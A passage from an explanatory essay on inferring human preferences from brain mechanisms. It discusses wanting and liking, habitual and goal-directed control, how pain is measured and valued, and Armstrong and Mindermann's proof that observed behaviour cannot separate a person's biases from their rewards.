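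The experiment therefore rules out a single cached value, but not every kind of caching. *Reward Bases* proposes that the brain stores a separate learned value for each type of reward and multiplies each by a weight that depends on the animal's current needs. If the weight on salt can go from negative to positive, this model would explain the salt rats' behavior without planning. It also accounts for findings that the standard rule can't explain, such as a weaker dopamine response to a cue on the first trial after its reward has lost value. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found a similar drop in rats that had eaten their fill, with no new pairing of cue and food.

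In *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* (2024), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes offers another possible explanation, that the rats generalised from experience. He points out that they may have been slightly short of salt at times earlier in their lives, and that their feed probably tasted a little salty. He doesn't think this is the most likely explanation. The main result is supported by earlier experiments that Zhang and colleagues describe, in which sodium-depleted rats sought out a sour or bitter flavour that experimenters had once mixed with salt, even though the rats had not yet tasted salt while depleted.

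This result is partly encouraging for anyone who hopes to infer preferences from the brain. A complete record of the rats' behaviour before the injection would have shown only that they loathed the salt lever, but their brains already contained whatever would make them want it when they ran short of sodium. A utility function can account for the change by treating salt for a sodium-depleted rat and salt for a healthy rat as different outcomes. But someone would have to work out that rule from the mechanism, because no stored number for the lever contains it.

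### Habits, goals and Pavlovian responses

Another common division is between two ways a brain gets from values to actions. Habitual control, which computer scientists call model-free, relies on cached values of actions. Goal-directed control, which they call model-based, uses a model of the world to predict where each action leads and then evaluates the outcomes. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for cheese, and somebody then poisons the cheese. Once the rat knows about the poison, goal-directed control should stop it from pressing, but habitual control will keep it pressing because its cached value for pressing the lever doesn't reflect the poison.

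Pavlovian control consists of built-in responses, such as approaching food and withdrawing from harm. Through learning, cues can come to trigger these responses. Wanting is largely Pavlovian. Pavlovian responses can occur even when they make the animal lose its reward. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* describes pigeons in a long box where a light at one end signalled food at the other. The pigeons walked to the light and pecked it even when this meant missing the food.

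Young children do something similar in a task described in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016). A child points at one of two trays and receives the treats on the other one. Three-year-olds who understand this still often point at the tray with five treats and get two. Judged by their choices alone, they would seem to prefer fewer treats. In adults, *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment* also reports competition between Pavlovian responses and learned action values.

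Goal-directed control sometimes lacks information that Pavlovian control can use. Byrnes describes an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then tested the rats while they were thirsty, without delivering either reward. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever. The others apparently had to learn by tasting it that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty, whereas the salt rats did not need such experience.

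A related experiment found that one animal can evaluate the same food in two ways. Rats that had learned while hungry to press a lever for food still pressed it often when they were full, but they rarely opened the flap to get the food. Whether a full rat appears to want food therefore depends on which of the two actions an observer watches.

### What the student wants

Suppose the student now has a third option. She can take the pill and go to the exam, go without taking it, or stay at home with her hand under the cold tap and fail. Suppose also that painkillers have often cured her headaches, that she goes to school every morning without thinking about it, and that the tap is already running beside her. The water soothes the burn only while it flows, but the pill works for hours. The processes might rank her options as follows.

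| Process | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed control | Exam without pill | Exam with pill | Tap |
| Habit | Exam with pill | Exam without pill | Tap |
| Wanting | Tap | Exam with pill | Exam without pill |
| Liking | Exam with pill | Tap | Exam without pill |

The goal-directed ranking uses her earlier utilities: 0.72 for going without the pill, 0.60 for taking it, and 0.2 for failing without pain. Habit favours pills because they have worked before, and it has no cached value for spending a school morning at the sink. Wanting favours the tap, which is in front of her and offers instant relief. Liking depends on how the morning would actually feel. Learning produces no ranking by itself, since she can know what the pill does without being drawn to it.

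None of these is obviously the student's real preference. Her utilities came from asking her to compare gambles, which requires imagining outcomes and weighing them, as goal-directed control does. So the choice of method, not evidence from her brain, may have determined which process we measured. If we had measured how fast she reached for each option, we might have gotten a different utility function.

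### How the processes share control

Her behaviour depends on how much influence each process has at the time. In an economics working paper, Letrouit (2023) suggests that the utility behind a decision is a weighted average of expected pleasure and a goal-directed utility, with weights that depend on factors such as stress and the complexity of the choice. Suppose the student's expected pleasure is 0.7 with the pill and 0.2 without it. If pleasure has a weight of 10%, not taking the pill scores 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.72 ≈ 0.67 and taking it scores 0.61, so she doesn't take it. If stress raises the weight to 30% while her pleasures and goals stay the same, the scores become about 0.56 without the pill and 0.63 with it, so she takes it.

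An average like this also needs a common scale. The unit of her goal-directed utilities is arbitrary, so we could multiply them all by ten. If we did that and left the pleasures alone, she would go without the pill even at the 30% weight. The weights therefore mean nothing until we decide how much pleasure counts as one unit of utility.

The systems can also influence each other. In *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022) gave people a two-stage decision task and asked them to rate a feature that had no bearing on the rewards. Simple habit learning would raise the ratings whenever a reward followed the feature. But the ratings also reflected whether the person's choice had been right in hindsight, which takes a model of the task to work out. Planning can thus alter the values that habits use. Robke and colleagues likewise concluded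 that both model-based and model-free mechanisms govern dopamine release in their rats. If so, an observer who found a cached value in the student's brain couldn't assume that it came only from past rewards, since her earlier reasoning might also have shaped it.

### Which process should count

Luke Muehlhauser argued for goal-directed control in a LessWrong post, *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012). He suggested that people violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms because three valuation systems contribute to choice and often conflict. The goal-directed system looks most like a utility function. He thought that, on reflection, he might accept its preferences as his values and reject the other two systems as approximations that evolved to save computation. That would help with coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people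 would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Muehlhauser admitted that nobody knew whether the goal-directed system used a coherent utility function.

Yudkowsky was suspicious of such a convenient answer. He imagined somebody announcing that "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!" Research on moral judgment suggests the worry is serious. Cushman (2013) distinguishes the value people place on outcomes from the value they place on actions, and links these to goal-directed and habitual learning respectively. The familiar example is pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Ayars (2016) explains that we feel conflicted because we value saving the five but disvalue the act of pushing. If Cushman is right, keeping only the goal-directed system could remove much of people's reluctance to push.

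Some people would welcome that result, and Muehlhauser could reply that reflection should decide. But such reflection presumably relies heavily on goal-directed thinking, so it isn't neutral between the systems. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post adds that natural selection acted only on the combined output of the systems, so we have no reason to trust any of them in isolation. Another asks where the goal-directed system gets its ultimate goals. The behavior of the thirsty rats suggests that it gets at least some of them from tasting things. If so, we can't discard the rest of the brain and expect the goals to make sense on their own.

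In reinforcement learning, reward is the immediate signal, and a value function estimates how much future reward a situation will lead to. Kaj Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the person comes to value those situations for their own sake. The pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to a concept encodes at least part of its value. The student may have begun to care about exams because passing them brought praise, but she now cares about passing for its own sake.

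This explains how people come to value things that evolution never prepared them for. But the salt lever became attractive without any history of reward, so past rewards can't be the full explanation. Sotala cites an earlier salt experiment to show that feelings adjust to the body's state. That experiment supports his account of how the brain encodes value, but not the claim that values come from past rewards. He also knows that wanting and liking can occur separately, and focuses on liking because wanting without liking seems closer to compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. It is reasonable, but it rests on an intuition about which desires matter that the neuroscience can't confirm.

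Feelings also spread to things people would rather not be bothered by. Sotala gives the example of someone whose fear of snakes grows into anxiety about zoos, and then about any situation that might lead to an invitation to one. His definition seems to make avoiding zoos one of her values, though she would probably call it a problem and might see a therapist about it.

Byrnes separates the source of reward from what the brain learns about it. In his model, innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem contain rules such as "if short of salt, eating salt is good". A learned value function, mainly in the striatum, estimates how good each thought is, based on what those circuits have rewarded before. Other learned predictors send the innate circuits predictions of particular bodily events, such as salt reaching the tongue.

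Byrnes uses this to explain both rat experiments. The salt lever appeared for eight seconds and the salt arrived as the lever withdrew, so the prediction of salt reached the innate circuits, which responded positively to it once the rat was salt-depleted. The thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to the drink and open a flap. Byrnes thinks bodily predictions fade quickly over such delays, so no prediction of the drink reached the innate circuits. He compares this to Dickinson's holiday in Sicily, where Dickinson ate watermelon, drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning Dickinson set off to find more watermelon and felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls. In a January 2026 update, Byrnes wrote that he had oversimplified, since some bodily predictions in people seem to reach further ahead.

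It is hard to say which part of Byrnes's model holds the student's utility function. The innate circuits respond to things like salt, thirst and a burnt hand, and they contain no rule about exams. If they defined what she wants, passing would matter to her only as a way of triggering them, and a drug that triggered them directly would do just as well. The learned value function does cover exams, but it also picks up habits. Byrnes gives the example of somebody who has fetched sweets from a shelf so often that walking to the shelf becomes appealing even when he isn't thinking of sweets. The function also evaluates thoughts rather than outcomes, so the student could value the same morning differently depending on whether she thinks of it as passing the exam or as three hours with a throbbing hand.

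## Pain as a quantity to be minimised

Almost anybody would rather hurt less, other things being equal, so pain should be an easier case than desire. The student's goals, habits and cravings conflict over the pill, but she too would rather her hand hurt less. If neuroscientists could find the quantity that her brain registers as pain, its negative would give them at least one term of a human utility function. However, researchers measure several quantities under the name of pain, and these can change independently, as wanting and liking can.

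### Nociception, intensity, unpleasantness and suffering

When the student touched the stove, nerve endings in her skin responded to the heat and sent signals up her spinal cord. This is nociception, the nervous system's detection of actual or threatened damage, and it can happen without any experience, as under a general anaesthetic. Pain intensity is how strong the burning feels, and unpleasantness is how much the feeling bothers her. The two can differ, just as a noise can be loud without being annoying. Suffering is broader and includes her reaction to what the pain could mean for her, such as fear that it will keep her from passing the exam.

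The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) revised its definition of pain in 2020, for the first time since 1979. It now defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that goes with actual or potential tissue damage, or that resembles an experience that does. According to an accompanying note, nobody can infer pain from activity in sensory neurons alone. The wording about resemblance allows for conditions such as fibromyalgia, in which, as *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* (2022) explains, people hurt without demonstrable damage. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner, in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, object that the definition requires a connection with tissue damage and then allows exceptions. The definition is also a problem for anyone hoping to compute pain, because it identifies pain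 by how it feels and gives no brain state to look for.

Experimenters can separate the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness, although people in pain don't usually do so. In 1997 Pierre Rainville and colleagues hypnotised volunteers, had them put a hand in painfully hot water, and suggested that the heat bothered them either more or less than usual. The volunteers' ratings of unpleasantness followed the suggestions, while their ratings of intensity stayed about the same. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex changed with the unpleasantness, but activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, which maps sensations onto the body, did not.

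Seymour (2019), in *Pain*, notes that patients can often still tell painful stimuli apart after taking opioids, or after an operation that destroys part of the cingulate cortex, even though the pain troubles them less. In pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows damage to a fold of cortex called the insula, patients say that a pinprick hurts and can say where, but they don't pull away, and some smile or laugh.

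Patients with pain asymbolia say they are in pain but don't find it unpleasant. If they are right, people don't minimise pain as such, and a utility function should subtract unpleasantness instead. By the IASP definition they aren't in pain, because pain has to be unpleasant, but the utility function should still subtract unpleasantness. The philosopher Colin Klein argues instead that these patients have lost a general concern for their own bodies, since they also tend to ignore threats. If so, pain is bad partly because of how the rest of the person responds to it, and a complete description of the pain itself would leave out its badness.

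### A pain score from a brain scan

The best-known attempt to turn pain into a number comes from Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood. In the first of four experiments, 20 healthy people felt heat on the forearm at four levels, from harmless warmth to a pain they rated 7 on a nine-point scale. A machine-learning program then assigned a weight to each of many small cubes of brain, so that the weighted sum of their activity predicted the ratings:

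predicted pain = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a₁ is the activity in the first cube, w₁ is its weight, and so on. Wager and colleagues tested the method on each person using weights learned from the other 19. The predictions were off by about one point on average.

They then applied the weights to new people. In one experiment, participants who still felt rejected after a recent breakup looked at photographs of their former partners between bouts of heat.

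| Comparison | People | Painful cases scored as pain | Other cases scored as not pain | Correct when picking the more painful of two conditions for the same person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painful heat and warmth, first experiment | 20 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Painful heat and warmth, different scanner | 33 | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Painful heat and photograph of former partner | 40 | 85% | 73% | 95% |
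| Painful heat and warmth, before an opioid | 21 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

The score predicted how much a stimulus hurt even after the researchers controlled for its temperature, so it reflects more than heat. In the last experiment, the opioid remifentanil cut the score by 53%, whether or not participants knew they were receiving it.

But the method doesn't provide a unit of pain that applies to everybody. It was most accurate at comparing two conditions for the same person, and that comparison only shows which condition hurt more. Classifying a single response requires a threshold, and Wager and colleagues had to estimate a new one when they changed scanners. They also trained the weights on people's ratings, so the method can't be used to tell whether one person's 7 is another person's 5.

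It is also unclear which aspect of pain the score measures. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* (2015) notes that ratings of intensity and unpleasantness usually correlate above 0.9, and that the 2013 experiments did not separate them. It also reports that painful input and people's efforts to regulate their own pain act through different brain systems. The student might therefore talk herself into minding the pain in her hand less without changing her score much.

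Since then researchers have added more scores. *The neurologic pain signature responds to nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory treatment vs placebo* (2022) describes one that predicts differences in pain ratings that neither the strength of the stimulus nor the original score explains. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* (2024) reports that earlier scores could not predict how much people grimace. It proposes another score, which has little or no overlap with the patterns for nociception, pain ratings, aversiveness or the value people place on avoiding pain. Anyone who wants to minimise "the" pain in a brain would have to choose among these scores, just as anyone looking for "the" desire has to choose between habits and goals.

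Chronic pain, which matters most for many patients, is even harder to measure. Wager and colleagues had not validated their score for patients' pain, and they warned that such a score could not rule out pain with an unusual basis in the brain. In 2023 Prasad Shirvalkar and colleagues studied four people who had severe chronic pain after a stroke or an amputation. For several months they recorded from electrodes implanted in the anterior cingulate and orbitofrontal cortex, while the patients regularly reported how much they hurt. Programs trained separately for each patient could predict that patient's pain. The programs relied mostly on sustained activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, which tended to differ from the brief responses to experimental heat. The result is encouraging for treatment, but programs fitted to four individuals don't provide a general definition of pain.

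### Pain as a signal for learning

In Seymour's view, pain exists mainly to direct behaviour away from harm. When a child touches a hot stove, pulling away limits the burn, but most of the benefit comes from the child avoiding the stove afterwards. Seymour offers this view to explain why pain is so hard to characterise. Pain is usually treated as a report on the state of the body, but it is an unreliable one because mood, attention and expectations all alter it.

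To learn this, a brain has to work out which of the actions before the burn was the mistake. Temporal-difference learning can do this for pain as it does for reward, using the error

error = pain now + pain predicted at the next step − pain predicted at this step

Suppose the student reaches across the cooker, which puts her hand over a hot ring, and she then gets a burn with a value of 10. She starts out predicting no pain and corrects each prediction by half of the error. After one burn, she predicts a pain of 5 when her hand is over the ring, but still predicts none when she reaches across the cooker. If she does it again, her prediction when she reaches rises to 2.5, because reaching now leads to a state in which she predicts a pain of 5. Her prediction when her hand is over the ring rises to 7.5. With more repetitions, she predicts pain at earlier steps, until she hesitates before she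 reaches.

If pain is a teaching signal, its strength should depend on more than the amount of damage, and Seymour describes several other influences. The brain combines the incoming signal with what it expected, so people who expect mild pain tend to feel less. It can also suppress pain that would interfere with something more urgent, such as escaping. Pain can also become a cue for something else, so animals that have learned that a painful stimulus comes before food may stop reacting to it as unpleasant and respond only with anticipation of the food.

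Seymour also predicts that a brief pain will feel stronger when the person can learn more from it, which is when they are uncertain about it, can do something about it, and will have chances to use what they learn. If so, a utility function based on the signal would count a burn as worse because the person could learn more from it. A hedonist can accept this, since the burn would hurt more. But researchers still disagree about whether control makes pain better or worse. *Controllability changes pain perception by increasing the precision of expectations* (2025) contrasts Seymour's kind of theory with the more intuitive idea that losing control makes the whole situation more unpleasant and so raises pain ratings.

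The learning account also casts doubt on whether pain is the right thing to minimise. Evolution shaped the pain signal to prevent harm, so the brain's objective could be to minimise either harm or pain. The student's pill would reduce her pain without healing her hand, and might worsen the injury if it let her use the hand carelessly. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, and few of us would want their condition. The student could aim to minimise both pain and harm, but we could not tell from a pain signal how much weight to give each.

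The systems that respond to pain may not all learn from the same signal. Seymour describes a hierarchy of them: reflexes, Pavlovian responses, learned actions and conscious planning. Reflexes have to be fast, so they use crude input from the spinal cord and brainstem, while planning can use the slower, more processed signal that he associates with conscious pain. Location in the brain doesn't isolate a pain quantity either. According to *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* (2025), brain scans have shown pain learning in the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, areas that researchers used to associate mainly with reward.

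A further difficulty is that a pain signal seems to contain both beliefs and preferences, which we have to separate to get from a brain to a utility function. A brain can't be sure how bad an injury is or how well it has healed. In the model of lingering pain in *Homeostasis after injury* (2026), the brain infers the state of the injury, uses this estimate to choose between rest and activity, and generates signals that we experience as pain. If so, the pain in the student's hand depends partly on what her brain believes about the burn.

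### What people pay to avoid pain

An economist might ignore the brain's signals and measure how much people will pay to avoid pain. If a series of shocks has a fixed disutility and small amounts of money have a steady value, the most a person will pay to avoid the shocks should also be fixed. Someone for whom the shocks are as bad as losing 30p should offer up to 30p, whether she has 40p or 80p.

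Vlaev, Seymour and colleagues (2009) tested this in *The Price of Pain and the Value of Suffering* with an auction in which people could spend money to avoid electric shocks. Their offers depended heavily on context. People offered more to avoid a medium shock if other recent shocks had been mild rather than severe. They also offered more when they had more cash to spend at that moment, but their overall wealth made no difference.

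A defender of fixed disutilities can explain the effect of recent shocks by saying that a medium shock may hurt less after a severe one. The context would then change the pain, not the value of avoiding a given amount of it. A utility function can allow for that if it assigns numbers to felt pain instead of voltage. The effect of cash in hand is harder to explain. Economists expect an extra penny to matter less to a richer person, but this doesn't explain the effect well, because overall wealth should then have mattered more than a little extra cash. A better defence is that people offer some share of whatever money is in front of them. Their dislike of shocks could then be stable, but we couldn't learn its size from the prices they offer.

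In the 2021 preprint *The aversive value of pain in human decision‐making*, the pain researcher Mathieu Roy and his coauthors paid people to accept shocks. The payment people demanded rose with the square of the pain they expected, so someone who wanted $1 for a pain rated 4 would want about $4 for a pain rated 8. A pain rating is therefore not a disutility, even for one person on one day. People who saw offers of up to $10 also demanded more for the same pain than people who saw offers of up to $5. Reviewers agreed that such effects depart from conventional rational choice theory, but thought the data left other explanations open.

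Prices may still be better than ratings. AlphaGalileo's press release *How much does it hurt?* describes research in which the prices people put on pain showed the effects of pain relief more consistently than ratings on the usual scale from one to ten. The researchers, among them the economist Carlos Alós-Ferrer, also claim that money allows more meaningful comparisons between people. This is plausible if each person has to decide what the numbers on a rating scale mean. But a pound matters more to somebody who is short of money, so equal prices don't show that two people's pains are equally bad. The auction results also suggest that the same person's price will change with the setting.

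It is also unclear whether pain belongs on the same scale as everything else. A 2018 LessWrong post, *A Simple Two-Axis Model of Subjective States*, argues that joy and suffering are separate quantities, not opposite ends of one line. If you see an old friend while you have a headache, you may be happy even though your head hurts as much as ever, and a single scale loses that information. A commenter replied that utility was meant to rank outcomes, not to describe experience, and that you still have to decide whether to meet the friend. Another answered that whether a given person's preferences can be ranked in this way is an empirical question. Even if they can, the ranking covers whole outcomes, so it doesn't assign a separate number to the headache.

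### Experiences or states of the world

A preference against pain could cover only the student's own pain, or other people's as well. This depends on the domain of her utility function, meaning the set of things to which it assigns numbers. Peter de Blanc (2009), in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, calls a function perception-determined if it depends only on what the agent will experience. Formally, if e(w) is everything she experiences in world w, then

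U(w) = f(e(w))

and two worlds that she could never tell apart must have the same utility. Her pleasure minus her pain is a function of this kind, but the number of living humans is not.

De Blanc argues that a utility function need not be perception-determined. Some people think it must be, because the outside world can affect your decisions only through your mind, but De Blanc says this confuses the mind doing the calculation with the future minds it imagines. When the student considers a plan, her predictions are all in her head, but they can be about anything. The axioms allow her to score a future by how she will feel in it or by whether her friend is alive in it.

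A commenter illustrates the difference with a choice between two pills when your best friend is dying. Pill A cures him but leaves you convinced for life that he died. With pill B, he dies, but you are convinced that he recovered and occasionally hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. A utility function determined by perception ranks pill B higher, but most people would presumably choose pill A.

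Another commenter objects that agents have access only to sense data, so any function they can actually calculate must be a function of sense data. Their evidence is limited to sense data, but that doesn't determine what they care about. Somebody choosing between the pills has the same evidence about both, and she takes the one she expects to give her worse experiences. One could reply that she chooses it for a moment of satisfaction now, but that moment would have to outweigh a lifetime of grief.

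For the student's own pain, it hardly matters whether the function is over her experiences or over the world, because if her hand seems to her to hurt, then it hurts. Other people's pain exists whether or not she finds out about it, and people do seem to care about it. Hirshon (2014) reports an experiment by the neuroscientist Molly Crockett in which 80 volunteers traded real money against real shocks. On average, they wanted twice as much money to shock a stranger as to shock themselves. They may have been avoiding guilt, which is an experience of their own, so the result doesn't prove that their preferences were about the stranger. But it does show that a term for one's own pain leaves out much of what people will pay to prevent.

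### Which processes are pains

A preference about others' pain can require us to identify computations outside the brain of the person who holds it. Suppose the student prefers apples to pears. To establish this from her brain, we need to know which computation it performs, but botanists can tell us what an apple is. Now suppose she prefers that nobody be in pain. We still need to identify the computation in her brain that makes this her preference. We also need a criterion for whether a physical process in any person, animal or machine is a pain, and how bad it is. If pain is itself a kind of computation, we have to identify computations everywhere her preference applies.

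An essay on the website Reducing Suffering calls such a criterion a sentience classifier. It would take a physical description of a system and return the emotions the system contains, with a value for each. It could be built from labelled examples, and the essay suggests basing the labels on people's reports, the trade-offs they make and the builder's own intuitions. Any instability in the price people put on pain would then enter the classifier through the labels.

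Identity theorists hold that pain is a particular type of physical state, traditionally the firing of C-fibres, which are nerve fibres that carry nociceptive signals. Taken literally, this example conflicts with the IASP's note that pain can't be inferred from sensory neurons alone, but a more complicated brain state could replace C-fibre firing. Wager and colleagues' score would suit an identity theorist quite well, because it depends on a pattern at particular places in a human brain. It can't be applied to an octopus, which has no such places, so an identity theorist has to decide whether the octopus feels no pain or has a physically different type of pain.

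Functionalists instead define pain by its causes and its effects on learning, planning and behaviour. *Reducing Suffering* borrows a distinction from the philosopher Ned Block. A "chauvinist" functionalist requires particular inputs and outputs, such as neural firings and limb movements, whereas a "liberal" one accepts any inputs and outputs as long as the computation has the right structure. The essay adds a choice between requiring an exact match to a known case and accepting a rough one. On the liberal view, a perfect digital copy of the student would match her exactly, while many animals and computer programs, and perhaps some crude physical processes, would match her roughly. The essay favours the liberal, rough version, and treats the choice as an ethical judgement about what to care about rather than a factual discovery.

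Seymour describes a definite computation that a functionalist can look for, but the learning theory doesn't determine how much of it is enough for pain. A few lines of code could perform the calculation about the cooker, with an error term and a prediction that moves back in time. On a loose criterion, that program has at least a trace of pain. A stricter functionalist could require the whole hierarchy, including reflexes, planning and the ability to turn the signal down in an emergency. The choice of criterion could matter a great deal, because a computer can run the short program billions of times.

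Even in humans, it can be hard to decide whether a state counts as pain. *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* (2020) applies measures developed in adults to babies, who can't report what they feel. Earlier scans had found broadly similar responses to painful stimuli in infants and adults, but there were differences, including no reported activity in the infants' amygdala or orbitofrontal cortex. An identity theorist has to decide whether the responses are similar enough to count as the same state, and a functionalist has to decide whether the infant's responses play the same role without the memories, expectations and worries that shape pain in adults. Neither can check the answer against the infant's own pain ratings, whereas Wager and colleagues used ratings to validate their score.

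Identity theory at least lets us look for pain without first settling which computation a system performs. Functionalism requires us to settle that first, so it is open to the worry that computations exist only relative to an observer's interpretation. Infra-Bayesian physicalism has a further problem with pain, because in its original form it doesn't allow an agent to prefer that a computation not run. A mistake about computation misdescribes one person's wishes if the preference is about apples, but if the preference is against pain, the mistake can also lead an AI that acts on those wishes to protect things that feel nothing or ignore things that suffer.

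## Why a choice mechanism does not fix a preference

Suppose neuroscientists knew how the student's brain gets from a burnt hand, an exam timetable and a packet of pills to an action, and could predict what she would do in any situation. They might still not know what she wants, because many combinations of wants and mistakes would produce the same behaviour. Somebody would still have to choose between those combinations.

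### Every policy maximises some utility function

We can write the trivial utility function that every agent has as a formula. A policy is a complete rule of behaviour that assigns an action to every situation. For any policy π, define the reward for taking action a in situation s as follows:

R_π(s, a) = 1 if π takes action a in s, and 0 otherwise

For any policy π, we can define a function that gives 1 to the action π outputs and 0 to every other action. An agent that follows π scores 1 at every step, the highest possible score, so π maximises this function. The construction works even for a thermostat or a falling stone. A program that produces π needs only a few extra lines to compute the function too.

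A utility function can fit even inconsistent choices if we include the rejected alternative in each outcome. Suppose the student would rather revise maths than chemistry, chemistry than history, and history than maths. No utility function over the three subjects fits these choices, because the number for maths would have to be higher than itself. But if the outcomes are "maths instead of chemistry", "history instead of maths" and so on, each appears in only one choice, so we can give the chosen outcome a higher number than the rejected one.

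The claim that humans have a utility function is therefore empty until we restrict the function, since no behaviour could count against it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has content because we fix the list of outcomes before checking the axioms. If the outcomes are the three subjects, the student's choices show that she has no utility function. We could also require the function to be short, or to stay the same from one menu to the next. Restrictions like these make the claim testable, but strict ones probably make it false of most people. A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, compares unrestricted utility functions to epicycles, the extra circles astronomers added to Earth-centred models of planetary motion. With enough epicycles, such a model fits any motion, so the only question left is whether it makes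 the calculations easier.

### Planner–reward pairs

Restricting the utility function doesn't account for mistakes, such as the student's misreading of the label. We still have to work out both what she wants and how she goes wrong in pursuing it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't determine both.

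One model represents a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the observer knows π in full, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. The salt rats' full policy, for example, would have included their sudden attraction to the lever.

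For every policy π and every reward function, there is a planner that produces π from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns π. Observing π therefore can't rule out any reward function. It also can't rule out any planner that can produce π, because such a planner does so for at least one reward function.

In the burnt hand example, suppose the pill doesn't cause drowsiness, but the student thinks it does. When she has a burn, she skips the pill on exam mornings and takes it on Saturdays. The first row of this table is the intended pair, which most of us would accept. The other rows follow Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions.

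| Planner | Reward | Leaving the pill on an exam morning was | An AI that believed this would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible, but misreads labels | Relief and passing are good | A mistake | Tell her what the label says |
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Exactly what she wanted | Leave her alone |
| Fully anti-rational (always picks the lowest reward) | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | The worst thing she could do | Make her take the pill before exams and hide it on Saturdays |
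| Indifferent (same policy for any reward) | 0 for everything | Neither good nor bad | Do anything at all |
| The sensible planner with its aims reversed | Pain and failing are good | A rare success | Hide the pills and make her fail |

All five pairs predict the same behaviour, so observing the student further can't identify the right one. An AI that picked the wrong pair could harm her greatly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this harm as regret, the reward lost by following one policy instead of the best one. They apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that whatever policy the AI follows, its regret under at least one possible reward function will be at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any of those functions. If the largest possible regret is 100 points, the AI can't guarantee that it will lose fewer than 50.

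The problem also appears if we try to estimate her reward function from probabilities. The probability of her behaviour given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. We can't calculate it without P(p), our opinion about how likely each kind of planner is before we look at her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

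### Why simplicity does not favour the intended pair

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The natural hope is that "she misread the label" is simpler than the odd alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, and argue that this hope fails:

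1. Take the simplest pair compatible with the policy. A short extra program applies its planner to its reward function and so produces the policy.
2. Given the policy, other short programs build the rational, anti-rational and indifferent pairs.
3. Those three pairs therefore can't be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair. If that pair takes a million bits and the extra steps take 200, they take at most 1,000,200.
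4. Two minus signs turn the intended pair into its reverse, so these two have nearly the same complexity.

The proof requires a programming language in which these steps are short. Someone could design a language that encodes the intended pair as a single 0, but they would already have to know which pair that is.

The remaining step is to show that the intended pair is substantially more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but offer it only as a conjecture. A reasonable account of a person has to specify the size of each of her biases. For example, anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements of what is irrational also vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of the questions, so these judgements seem to contain information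 that isn't in the policy. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* makes the same point, that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her whole policy.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because a description can answer more questions than the policy does without being longer than the shortest program for the policy. If the student's brain worked by feeding a set of wants into a planner, describing those two parts might be the shortest way to generate her behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they are built from the policy. Nobody has ruled this out, though it seems unlikely for a brain in which habits, Pavlovian responses and planning all influence what a person does.

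The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. A program that looks for the lowest number needn't be any longer than one that looks for the highest, so simplicity gives us hardly any reason to think that the student wants relief rather than pain. We could exclude this pair by assuming that people don't want to suffer, but that is an assumption about what they want.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones wouldn't count much against the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow a hybrid that treats the student as indifferent on weekdays and fully rational at weekends. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's short statement of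 the result, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He finds it suggestive, but it doesn't clearly extend to every technique that machine-learning researchers use to favour simple models.

### Whether looking inside the brain helps

Two brains can produce the same behaviour in different ways, so examining the mechanism might let us choose between the pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example where this seems to work. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. She can lose only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants to win money and judged from the cards that she would. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants him to win, and judged from his confidence that he would.

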